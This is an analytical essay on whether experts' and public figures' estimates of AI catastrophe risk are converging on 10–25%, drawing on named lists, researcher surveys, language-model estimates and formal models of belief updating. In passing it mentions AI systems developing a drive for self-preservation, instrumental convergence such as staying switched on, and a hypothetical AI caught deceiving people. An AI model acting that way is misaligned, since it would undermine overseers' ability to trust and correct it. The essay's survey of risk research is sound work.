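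Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show *Doom Debates*, estimated the chance of AI catastrophe at roughly 50% in 2025, and his *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* gives the same figure in 2026. He moved no closer to the band, despite spending much of that year questioning people who disagreed with him.

### People who rose from low figures

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, has moved from below the band to a range that includes all of it. Alexander reported Aaronson's estimate as 2% in March 2023. In October 2026 Aaronson himself said 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom. The upper figure covers all kinds of scenarios in which people doom themselves and AI plays some causal role. If the 2% was only for AI killing everyone on its own initiative, the broader definition could explain much of the rise. But even the bottom of the new range is two and a half times the old figure,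 so he probably did become more worried.

The philosopher William MacAskill is a weaker case. Alexander listed him at 3%, and a later podcast interview is the source for a range of 1–10%. The 3% lies inside that range and very close to its midpoint in log-odds, 3.2%, so MacAskill may not have changed his estimate at all. Comparing the 3% with only the top of the range would suggest a threefold increase.

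Less famous people have described in more detail how their estimates rose. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) reports that his estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, which is inside the band, in a little over a year. The increase is 0.78 units of log-odds, more than the difference between Paul Christiano's estimates on good and bad days. Robins found it reassuring that non-catastrophic AI incidents had got the attention of companies and governments, but he still doubted that developers could identify and stop a rogue superintelligence in time.

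An economist whose low estimate rose in 2026 told Shapira that he had previously considered only one scenario, in which a godlike and alien AI decides to kill everyone. He still found the arguments for that scenario plainly wrong, but he raised his estimate after thinking about AI agents, reading other people's forecasts, and realising that he had been ignoring the most likely ways for things to go wrong.

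Robins's estimate rose towards the band, and Aaronson's probably did too. But a rising estimate need not stop within the band, since half of Aaronson's new range lies above 25%.

### Counting two lists

Individual histories can't show how common mid-range figures are, so it helps to count the figures in complete lists. Alexander's list of March 2023 is short. The version released by SSC Podcast (2023) names six people and also gives 5–10% for the median machine learning researcher and about 30% for the average person working on AI alignment.

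The second list is a table of 39 named entries, as of December 2026, in a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia. Many entries are ranges, so the number of people in each category depends on how one treats them. The strictest rule counts people only if their whole range fits in one category. Other rules place each range by its midpoint, calculated in percentage points or in log-odds. The table below uses 10–20% for Hinton, which is his estimate after weighing other people's views.

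| List and rule | Below 10% | 10–25% | Between 25% and 50% | 50% or more | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's list, 7 people including himself | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Encyclopedia table, whole range must fit | 6 | 8 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| Encyclopedia table, midpoint in percentage points | 9 | 9 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| Encyclopedia table, midpoint in log-odds | 10 | 11 | 0 | 15 | 3 |

Under the strict rule, the eight people in the band are Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, Hinton, Elon Musk, Toby Ord, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, the podcaster Lex Fridman and the former US regulator Lina Khan. Twelve others can't be placed under that rule. Ten of them gave ranges that overlap or touch the band, and the other two, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, said only that the risk is above zero. The midpoint rules still don't place Altman, Hassabis or Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of "above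 10%" has no upper limit. Benjamin Mann's range of 0–10% has no midpoint in log-odds, because the log-odds of 0% aren't finite, but any reasonable best guess would put him below 10%.

The 50%-or-more group is the largest under every rule, partly because it covers half of the percentage scale, while the band covers only 15 points. Under the strict rule, there are six people in the ten points below 10%, about five per ten points in the band, and about two per ten points between 50% and 90%. The range below 10% is therefore the most crowded in percentage points. In log-odds, the band is the most crowded of the three, because the people below 10% are spread over a very wide range. The table shows some clustering in the band, but whether it is the main cluster depends on the scale.

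Two debatable entries offset each other. Hinton would move into the 50%-or-more group if the count used his own impression of the risk. Christiano would move from that group into the 10–25% band if the table used his 22% estimate for an AI takeover instead of his 50% estimate for any irreversible failure.

The share of people in the band was one in seven on Alexander's list and is about one in five in the encyclopedia table. This difference is too small to be evidence of convergence, since one more mid-range name on Alexander's 2023 list would have erased it. Only five people appear on both lists: Aaronson, MacAskill, Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. None of them moved from outside the band to wholly inside it. Alexander lists Karnofsky at 50% and the table gives 10–90%, but the table's figure dates from August 2022, seven months before Alexander made his list, so it doesn't show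 a later change.

### What the lists leave out

Alexander warned that his list was missing people with high estimates. He knew Yudkowsky wasn't the only person above 50%, but he had trouble thinking of others who were famous and had given a specific number. The encyclopedia table has filled much of that gap. Part of the growth in high figures between the two lists therefore reflects better coverage, though the lists don't show how much.

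The newer table also has omissions, including Shapira at 50%, the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%, and Alexander, whose current 20% would add a ninth person to the band. It also leaves out Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes her 2023 answer of about 20%, but the question was how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100.

People who decline to give a number are especially easy to miss. The table omits the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the best-known critics of the AI industry's claims, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but the title's prediction runs only to 2030. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. If sceptics like these gave figures, they would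 probably add entries at the low end of the table.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers is harder to place inside or outside the band. Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that until recently he worried more about climate change. He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. Both men changed what they were doing in 2026, which would not show up in a list of percentages.

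The table's total for December 2026 also mostly reflects what people thought in earlier years, when AI was much less capable. Only five of the 39 entries are dated 2026, and none of those five (below 1%, 5%, 5–50%, above 10% and 50%) is wholly in the band. Nine entries have no date, and Shane Legg's is dated May 2025 although he gave the figure in 2011.

The people listed also answered different questions. Simon Fraser University therefore warns against careless direct comparisons of the entries on its own list, and groups people by whether they think external controls on AI are enough. That grouping is more informative than the numbers in at least one respect, because it would separate Yampolskiy from someone who also expects disaster but thinks people could still prevent it.

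## Surveys and standing panels of experts

Lists of p(doom) figures generally include only people who are fairly well known and willing to state a number in public. Surveys also reach people who are neither, and respondents usually answer anonymously, so they have much less reason to choose a figure for its effect on an audience. If experts in general favoured the 10–25% band, their survey answers should cluster there too.

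### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

The best historical baseline is a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round. The 2,778 participants had all published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year. Nearly all answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

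| Cause named in the question | Year | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation (points) | Width of the middle half (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 |
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0 | 19 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0 | 29 |
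| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 |

Every mean is within the 10–25% range, but the medians are either below it or exactly at its lower edge. The answers are also slightly inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it, yet it got the higher median and mean. Different people answered the two questions, so the inconsistency is between groups and not within any one person's answers.

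Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the public alarm of 2023 began. Researchers' combined forecast for AI that outperforms people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Their probabilities of extinction, and the spread of those answers, hardly changed. But the 2022 samples were small. Allowing only for sampling error, the true change in the mean answer to the first question could have been anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four.

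AI Impacts also asked almost all respondents how good or bad the long-run effect of such AI would be. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median was 5%. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. So roughly 28% were in the 10–25% band and 62% were below it, though the share in the band is slightly higher if some answered exactly 25%.

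That share is surprisingly close to the share among the 39 named entries in the encyclopedia table, where 21% to 28% are in the band, depending on how one treats ranges. Most of the researchers were below the band, whereas the table has a smaller share of low estimates and a much larger share of high ones, with more people at 50% or above than below 10%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed.

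Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays one criticism of the survey, that a preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination. This criticism concerns which questions deserve attention. Self-selection is a greater threat to the survey's estimates, because only 15% of the invited researchers took part and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so.

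AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to think this bias was small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This last result is the most convincing, because people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to answer a survey to warn others about it.

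### How a mean can land in the band

The survey's mean answer falls inside the 10–25% band, but the median answer to the same question is about a third as high and falls below it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the mean, 14.4% within 100 years, rather than the median, and presents it with the closely similar figures of Amodei, Bengio and Hinton.

A small example shows how the two can differ so much. Suppose ten researchers answer as follows:

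0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 50%, 85%

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%, although none of the ten people gave a figure between 10% and 25%. The two highest answers account for 135 of the 162 points, and the mean of the other eight is 3.4%. AI Impacts found the same median and mean for its first question in 2023.

Averaging in log-odds greatly reduces the influence of those two people. With 0.1% in place of the 0%, it gives about 5%.

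The real answers were less lopsided than this. The middle half of answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points, so about a quarter of respondents must have given 19% or more, and some of those were surely in the band. A mean of 16% doesn't show that a typical researcher believes anything close to 16%, but a government that trusted all the researchers equally could reasonably use it when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

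### The panel of May and June 2026

More recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports estimates, collected from 19 May to 10 June 2026, of the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The experts estimated this probability separately for scenarios of slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

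| AI progress by 2030 | Median expert, by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Only one of these six figures is in the 10–25% band, at its lower edge. Someone who accepted both rows and considered the two scenarios equally likely would put the risk by 2100 at 6%, and would reach 10% only if they were certain of rapid progress.

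The event in the question also differs from most definitions of doom. AI could kill a tenth of humanity without killing everyone, so the same experts should give a lower probability of extinction. But the question excludes futures in which people permanently lose control to AI and few die, and including those would raise the figures, perhaps by a lot.

The pace of progress can move the median expert's estimate from 2% to 10%, a change of 0.74 units of log-odds, compared with 0.48 across the whole band from 10% to 25%. If the coming years clearly match the rapid scenario, many panel members should therefore raise their overall estimates towards 10%, the bottom of the band, in response to the same evidence. The panel's written comments give some support to this, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller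 disasters would prompt governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Even assuming rapid progress, the panel put the near-term risk much lower than Hubinger did. Its estimate of 1% by the end of 2030 averages about 0.2% a year, while his "above 10%" for extinction within a decade implies at least about 1% a year.

Experts disagree considerably, which the medians do not show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. That split is for all the panel's questions, not specifically the one on catastrophe. They also found that most experts forecast far less than the imminent superintelligence lab leaders have warned of, which may partly explain why the panel's risk figures are lower too.

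Experts give much higher probabilities when the definition of disaster includes smaller events. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70% and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event happens, the experts saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 15% by that year. That figure is similar to many p(doom) estimates, but it refers to an event closer in scale to a major industrial accident.

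Another study used the word "catastrophic" for events of intermediate size. Noetel (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, which collects anonymous judgements over several rounds. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts could see their peers' reasoning and revise their answers between rounds. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, they put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10%, according to the team's summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*. The study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. This threshold is much lower than the LEAP panel's, so reporting only the percentage and the word "catastrophe" would make these experts seem far more pessimistic than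 that panel.

### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems now produce such estimates too. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the research on superforecasters. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Both limits are compatible with the LEAP medians. The forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050, so they attribute less than about 59% of the total risk to AI. The median LEAP expert attributed 30% of this century's risk to AI if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid.

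The project also covers losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds, which happen often enough for people to check some of the forecasts. The results may indicate how far to trust the others.

Ordinary language models give higher answers that vary little from model to model. In November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models AI Impacts' first question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers of 2023. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones but did not give higher estimates. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released on or after that date.

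This is the clearest narrowing of estimates in any of these surveys, but it probably shows very little about the risk. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the models' estimates were unlikely to be independent. The models were presumably trained on much of the same text, including published p(doom) figures. More expensive models did give somewhat higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, and copying alone doesn't obviously explain that difference. But someone who asks several chatbots is likely to get an answer of "about 10%" each time and could easily mistake the repetition for expert agreement.

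### Specialists in AI safety

AI safety specialists usually give higher figures than other AI researchers. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, helps explain the difference. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with statements about risk on a five-point scale, so their answers can't be converted into a p(doom).

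Field found two camps. The first saw future AIs as controllable tools without goals of their own. Its members tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. The second camp saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

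The experts were less sharply divided than the word "camps" suggests. Their average response to the statement that future AIs will be tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral, with a standard deviation of 1.07. If half had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, the standard deviation would have been about 2. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

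The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that AIs with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In Field's detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which is inconsistent with this.) Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to learn them. The safety researchers in the sample, at most about ten people, may also account for part of the link, since they were well informed and very concerned. Grace and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their much larger sample, where people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities.

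Safety specialists were already giving estimates within or above the 10–25% range before 2023. In 2021, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, surveyed people at six organisations involved in long-term AI risk. The 44 respondents gave a median probability of 20% that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research. For the same outcome caused by AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean 40%. The median answer to this second question was 70% among MIRI respondents and 26% among those from OpenAI, so the overall result depended heavily on who replied.

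Another survey at about the same time reached 75 people from a wider range of organisations. Their median estimate for an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and their mean was 23%. The lower result is puzzling because this survey's definition was broader and included people's misuse of AI. Having fewer respondents from MIRI probably explains some of the gap. The form may explain more, since it offered fourteen answers below 10% and only two above 90%.

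The most recent comparable figures are from February 2026, when 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but nine people said 70% or more. The question covered all causes, so figures for AI alone may have been lower. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they already shared a particular set of ideas.

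These surveys don't show that safety specialists moved into the 10–25% range after 2023. Their typical figure was between 10% and 30% in 2021, depending on the question, and 25% in 2026. The familiar public estimates of 10–25% are two to five times the typical AI researcher's 5%, but ordinary for a safety specialist. They may even be a little low for that group, and some specialists say they have given lower figures in public than in private.

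The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* was even more pessimistic. Self-selection may not be the only reason, because the organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to AI Impacts' question and asked respondents to choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank.

### What repeated surveys can reveal

A repeated survey can show whether a whole profession's answers are converging if the question stays the same. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical for this purpose. But the respondents differ from one round to the next, and in 2023 AI Impacts invited authors from six conferences and journals instead of two. The spread of answers could have stayed the same while many researchers moved into the 10–25% range and just as many moved out.

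A larger sample can also create a false impression of convergence. On AI Impacts' first question, the standard error of the mean, which measures how precisely a survey estimates the average, fell from about 1.8 points in 2022 to 0.6 in 2023 because almost nine times as many people answered. Individual answers were as far apart as before. Grace and colleagues give the same warning about their forecasts of when AI will outperform people, where the uncertainty range around the average also narrowed.

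Another limitation is that the published rounds end in 2023, just when the supposed convergence begins. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ the following year. A newer survey suggests that concern has grown, although its questions and sample differ too much from those of AI Impacts to measure the change. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. Wanting a slowdown is also compatible with almost any p(doom) above zero.

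A standing panel is better suited to detecting convergence because researchers can question the same people again. LEAP has already recorded one shift in opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months up to spring 2026. If the institute repeats its catastrophe question, it can check whether people who started far from the 10–25% band moved towards it. The cause of any movement will still be hard to identify, because panel members can read the published medians before they answer again, and anchoring and social conformity could then produce the same movement as shared evidence.

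Percentage points alone would be particularly misleading for the panel's superforecasters. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the 88 superforecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Their answers cluster tightly on an ordinary chart, but the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. The median for the tournament's 29 AI experts was 3%, only about eight times the superforecasters' median.

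## What formal models of belief predict

If a panel's estimates drift towards 10%, its members could be responding to events, to one another, or to a number they keep seeing in the news. Formal models of belief help separate these causes, because each cause would move different people's estimates in different directions.

### Shared evidence

Bayes' rule comes from writing the probability that doom (D) and a piece of evidence (E) both occur in two ways: P(D|E) × P(E) and P(E|D) × P(D), where P(D|E) means the probability of D given E. The two are equal, so P(D|E) = P(E|D) × P(D) / P(E). The same formula holds for no doom, and dividing one formula by the other cancels P(E):

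P(D|E) / P(not D|E) = [P(E|D) / P(E|not D)] × [P(D) / P(not D)]

The bracket containing E is called the likelihood ratio. In log-odds, the rule becomes:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio)

People who interpret new evidence in the same way all multiply their odds of catastrophe by the same factor. If three people with very different estimates learn something that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, each person's odds triple.

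| Old estimate | Old odds | New odds | New estimate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 3 to 99 | 2.9% | +0.48 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 3 to 9 | 25% | +0.48 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | +0.48 |

All three estimates rise, and the gap between the highest and lowest grows from 89 percentage points to about 93. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would instead lower them to 0.3%, 3.6% and 75%, moving the person who started at 1% further from the 10–25% band.

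Evidence interpreted the same way by everyone therefore can't both raise low estimates and lower high ones. Yet Robins's estimate rose into the 10–25% band, while Scott Alexander's fell into it. If both changes were real, something else must have affected at least one of them.

Enough evidence can overwhelm almost any starting estimate, and it should usually push people towards 0% or 100% rather than the middle, because doom either happens or doesn't. After ten independent pieces of evidence like the one in the table, all three people would be above 99.8%. After ten reassuring pieces, they would all be close to 0%.

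The exception is evidence about how often something happens. Suppose two people start at 1% and 90%, and each gives their starting opinion as much weight as 100 observed cases. If they then observed 1,000 civilisations building advanced AI, 150 of which ended in catastrophe, their estimates would move to about 14% and 22%. Nobody has such data for AI, so estimates could not have reached the 10–25% band this way.

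People's estimates can also converge if they disagree about what the evidence means. For both to end at 15%, someone at 1% would have to consider the evidence about 17 times as likely if catastrophe is coming, and someone at 90% would have to consider it about 51 times as likely if catastrophe is not coming. Less extreme disagreements of this kind are easy to imagine. If a company catches its AI deceiving people, one person may take this mainly as evidence that AIs deceive people, and another as evidence that companies catch them when they do. Economic forecasters behave somewhat like this. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, report that forecasters seem to have the same public data but interpret it through different models.

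### Private evidence and Aumann's theorem

Two people with different private evidence can have good reasons to move their estimates towards each other. Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) gives the example of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every possible bias equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private. The one who gets heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who gets tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both change their estimate to 1/2.

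If both had seen heads, both would have said 2/3 and then moved up to 3/4. So hearing the same estimate from someone else can be a reason to change one's own. Suppose two people with independent evidence both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, then learn each other's estimate. If both started at 50%, each has found strong evidence against catastrophe, and together they should drop to about 1%. If both started at 1%, each has found strong evidence for it, and together they should rise to 55%. Staying at 10% makes sense if they have the same evidence, but not if each has new evidence to share.

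By Aumann's agreement theorem, if two people have the same priors (their probabilities before receiving any evidence) and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

The proof starts with the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between two people, Ann and Bob. This set divides into pieces according to what Ann might have learned. Her probability must be the same on every piece, or it would not be common knowledge, so it is also her probability given the whole set. The same is true for Bob. Because they started with the same priors, their probabilities given the whole set must be equal.

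Ann and Bob can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann shows this with four equally likely possibilities, which could be cards numbered 1 to 4. Someone draws a card, and Ann and Bob each estimate the probability that it is either the 1 or the 4. Ann learns only whether the card is one of the lower two or one of the upper two, and Bob learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann's probability is 50% and Bob's is 33%, and each can work out the other's. But Bob can't rule out the 3, and with that card Ann would not know whether his probability was 33% or 100%.

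Ann and Bob resolve the disagreement by telling each other their estimates. When Bob says 33%, Ann learns that the card isn't the 4. If it were the 3, she would now drop to 0%. She repeats 50% instead, so Bob can rule out the 3 and move to 50% too.

The public debate about p(doom) has almost none of these features. People rarely respond to one another's numbers in rounds, and their figures often refer to different events. A bare percentage also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In the coin example, someone who says 2/3 may have seen one toss or four, and a listener who doesn't know which can't tell how far to adjust their own estimate. Cowen and Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, call another person's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows, but this is true only under the theorem's strong assumptions.

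Equal priors may be the least realistic assumption in Aumann's theorem. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily about probabilities, which might be evidence against the assumption. He didn't consider it conclusive, because such people may suspect each other of systematic biases. Even if every condition held, the theorem would predict only that people agree, not whether they agree on 2%, 15% or 95%.

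### Averaging with other people

A simpler way to use other people's opinions is to average them with one's own. Suppose a person's independent impression is 50%, other people say 5%, and the person gives the others 75% of the weight. The all-things-considered estimate is then:

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5% = 16.25%

The same calculation in log-odds gives about 10%. Both results are in the band, although neither the person's own impression nor other people's estimate is. Geoffrey Hinton's two figures fit this pattern, since the higher one is his own impression and the lower one is adjusted for other people's views.

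The method used to combine two estimates can change the result a lot. In *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, Reeves and Pennock ask what someone who gives a claim a 90% probability should think after hearing that a friend gives it 30%. With equal weights, averaging the probabilities gives 60%, averaging the log-odds gives 66%, and averaging the odds gives 82%. If both people started at 50% and had independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives 79%. They write that most people would move at most halfway to the friend's figure, although the theory behind Aumann's result often justifies going further.

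Averaging can raise low estimates and lower high ones at the same time, which evidence cannot do if everyone reads it in the same way. If people at 1% and 90% both gave 75% of the weight to a group at 15%, they would end at 11.5% and 33.75%.

In each round of the DeGroot model, each person replaces their estimate with an average of everyone's current estimates, weighted by how much attention they give each person. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) gives the condition for consensus, which is that after some number of rounds, at least one person's starting estimate must have influenced everybody. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates. If the three people at 1%, 10% and 90% gave everyone equal weight, they would agree on 34% when averaging percentages, but on 18%, which is within the 10–25% band, when averaging log-odds.

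Such complete agreement doesn't fit a debate in which some people remain near 0% and others near 99%. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds stubbornness, which *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) defines as attachment to one's initial opinion. It runs from 0 for a completely open person to 1 for someone who never moves. With θ for stubbornness, each round works like this:

new estimate = (1 − θ) × average of current estimates + θ × own starting estimate

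Suppose four people start with estimates of 1%, 5%, 30% and 99%, and those at 1% and 99% never change their estimates. The two in the middle each give 40% of the weight to the person at 1%, 10% to the person at 99%, and 50% to each other. The table shows the estimates that result from repeated averaging.

| Starting estimate | Final estimate if the middle two are open (θ = 0) | Final estimate if they are half stubborn (θ = 0.5) |
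|---|---|---|
| 1% (never moves) | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 20.6% | 13.5% |
| 30% | 20.6% | 23.5% |
| 99% (never moves) | 99% | 99% |

This matches the popular claim about p(doom), in which the extremes stay where they are and everyone else settles in the 10–25% band. But nothing in the model requires them to settle there. If the middle two gave equal attention to both extremes and were completely open to influence, they would settle at 50%, whatever their starting estimates.

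The model can also fit almost any history. For the 39 people in the encyclopedia table, it would need 39 levels of stubbornness and 1,482 independent attention weights, but most of those people have given only one or two public estimates. Its ability to reproduce the pattern is therefore very weak evidence that averaging caused it.

The most useful prediction of averaging models is that no opinion can leave the range of the initial ones. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), a paper on discussions between language models, points out that this holds for both DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen averaging. If everyone in a group started between 5% and 20% and several later passed 30%, averaging within the group could not explain the change, which would require new evidence or outside influence. This test works best in small groups, because larger ones are more likely to include people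 near 0% and 99%, which leaves almost no room outside the range.

In bounded-confidence models, people listen only to those whose opinions are close enough to their own, so separate clusters can form even if nobody is stubborn. People near 0% are close to the 10–25% band if distance is measured in percentage points, but not if it is measured in log-odds.

### Cascades

Averaging gives some weight to everyone's opinion, whereas in an informational cascade people follow earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can happen to sensible people who have no wish to conform.

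In their basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, such as a new product. Each has a private clue that is more likely to be right than wrong, and each sees earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. The first person follows their own clue. If the second makes the same choice, the third should copy them even if their own clue points the other way, because the two earlier choices outweigh it. The third choice then reveals nothing new, so the fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position.

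Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. Even if the clues are barely better than coin tosses, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is below 0.1%. If each clue is right 75% of the time, about 19% of cascades settle on the wrong choice. Cascades are also fragile, because even thousands of imitators add no information to the first few decisions. A single public clue, even one slightly weaker than each person's private clue, can make people use their own clues again. With an average of ten public clues per 1,000 people, the chance of reaching the correct cascade rises from 81% to 98%.

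This mechanism fits a choice between two options better than a percentage. Someone deciding whether to sign a public warning about extinction sees who has already signed, but not why. An exact p(doom) reveals much more about a person's evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the correct one. Rounding weakens this effect. If everyone says "10%", a person whose private evidence points to 12% may say the same, so later listeners never learn about the difference.

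A cascade could explain why many people began to take AI risk seriously at about the same time, and perhaps why they use the same few round numbers. It does not explain well why people who have laid out their reasoning in detail would agree precisely.

### Reputation

People in a cascade are trying to be right. In reputational models, people also want to look competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers may ignore what they know and copy other managers' investments to protect their reputations in the job market.

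*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out the model. Managers are either smart or dumb, and don't know which they are. Smart managers see part of the same truth, so their information tends to agree, while dumb managers see random noise. Manager A decides first whether to invest, and Manager B sees that decision before making their own. Later the market sees how the investment turned out and judges both managers.

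Suppose half of all managers are smart, smart managers' information is right 80% of the time, and two smart managers always get the same information. Manager A decides not to invest, but manager B's information favours investing. The table shows the probability the market would give to B being smart if it assumes that B's choice reflects B's information.

| B's choice | If B turns out right | If B turns out wrong | Average |
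|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Go against A | 53% | 13% | 33% |

Being wrong along with A does B very little harm, since the same bad luck can mislead two smart managers, but being wrong alone is disastrous. Even being right alone earns B less credit than being right together, because a disagreement rules out the possibility that both are smart. When their information conflicts, B can't tell which choice is right, so B copies A.

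Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required smart managers' information to be correlated in this way. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that herding generally doesn't require this correlation. In most versions of the model, a manager will sometimes copy even when everyone's information is independent.

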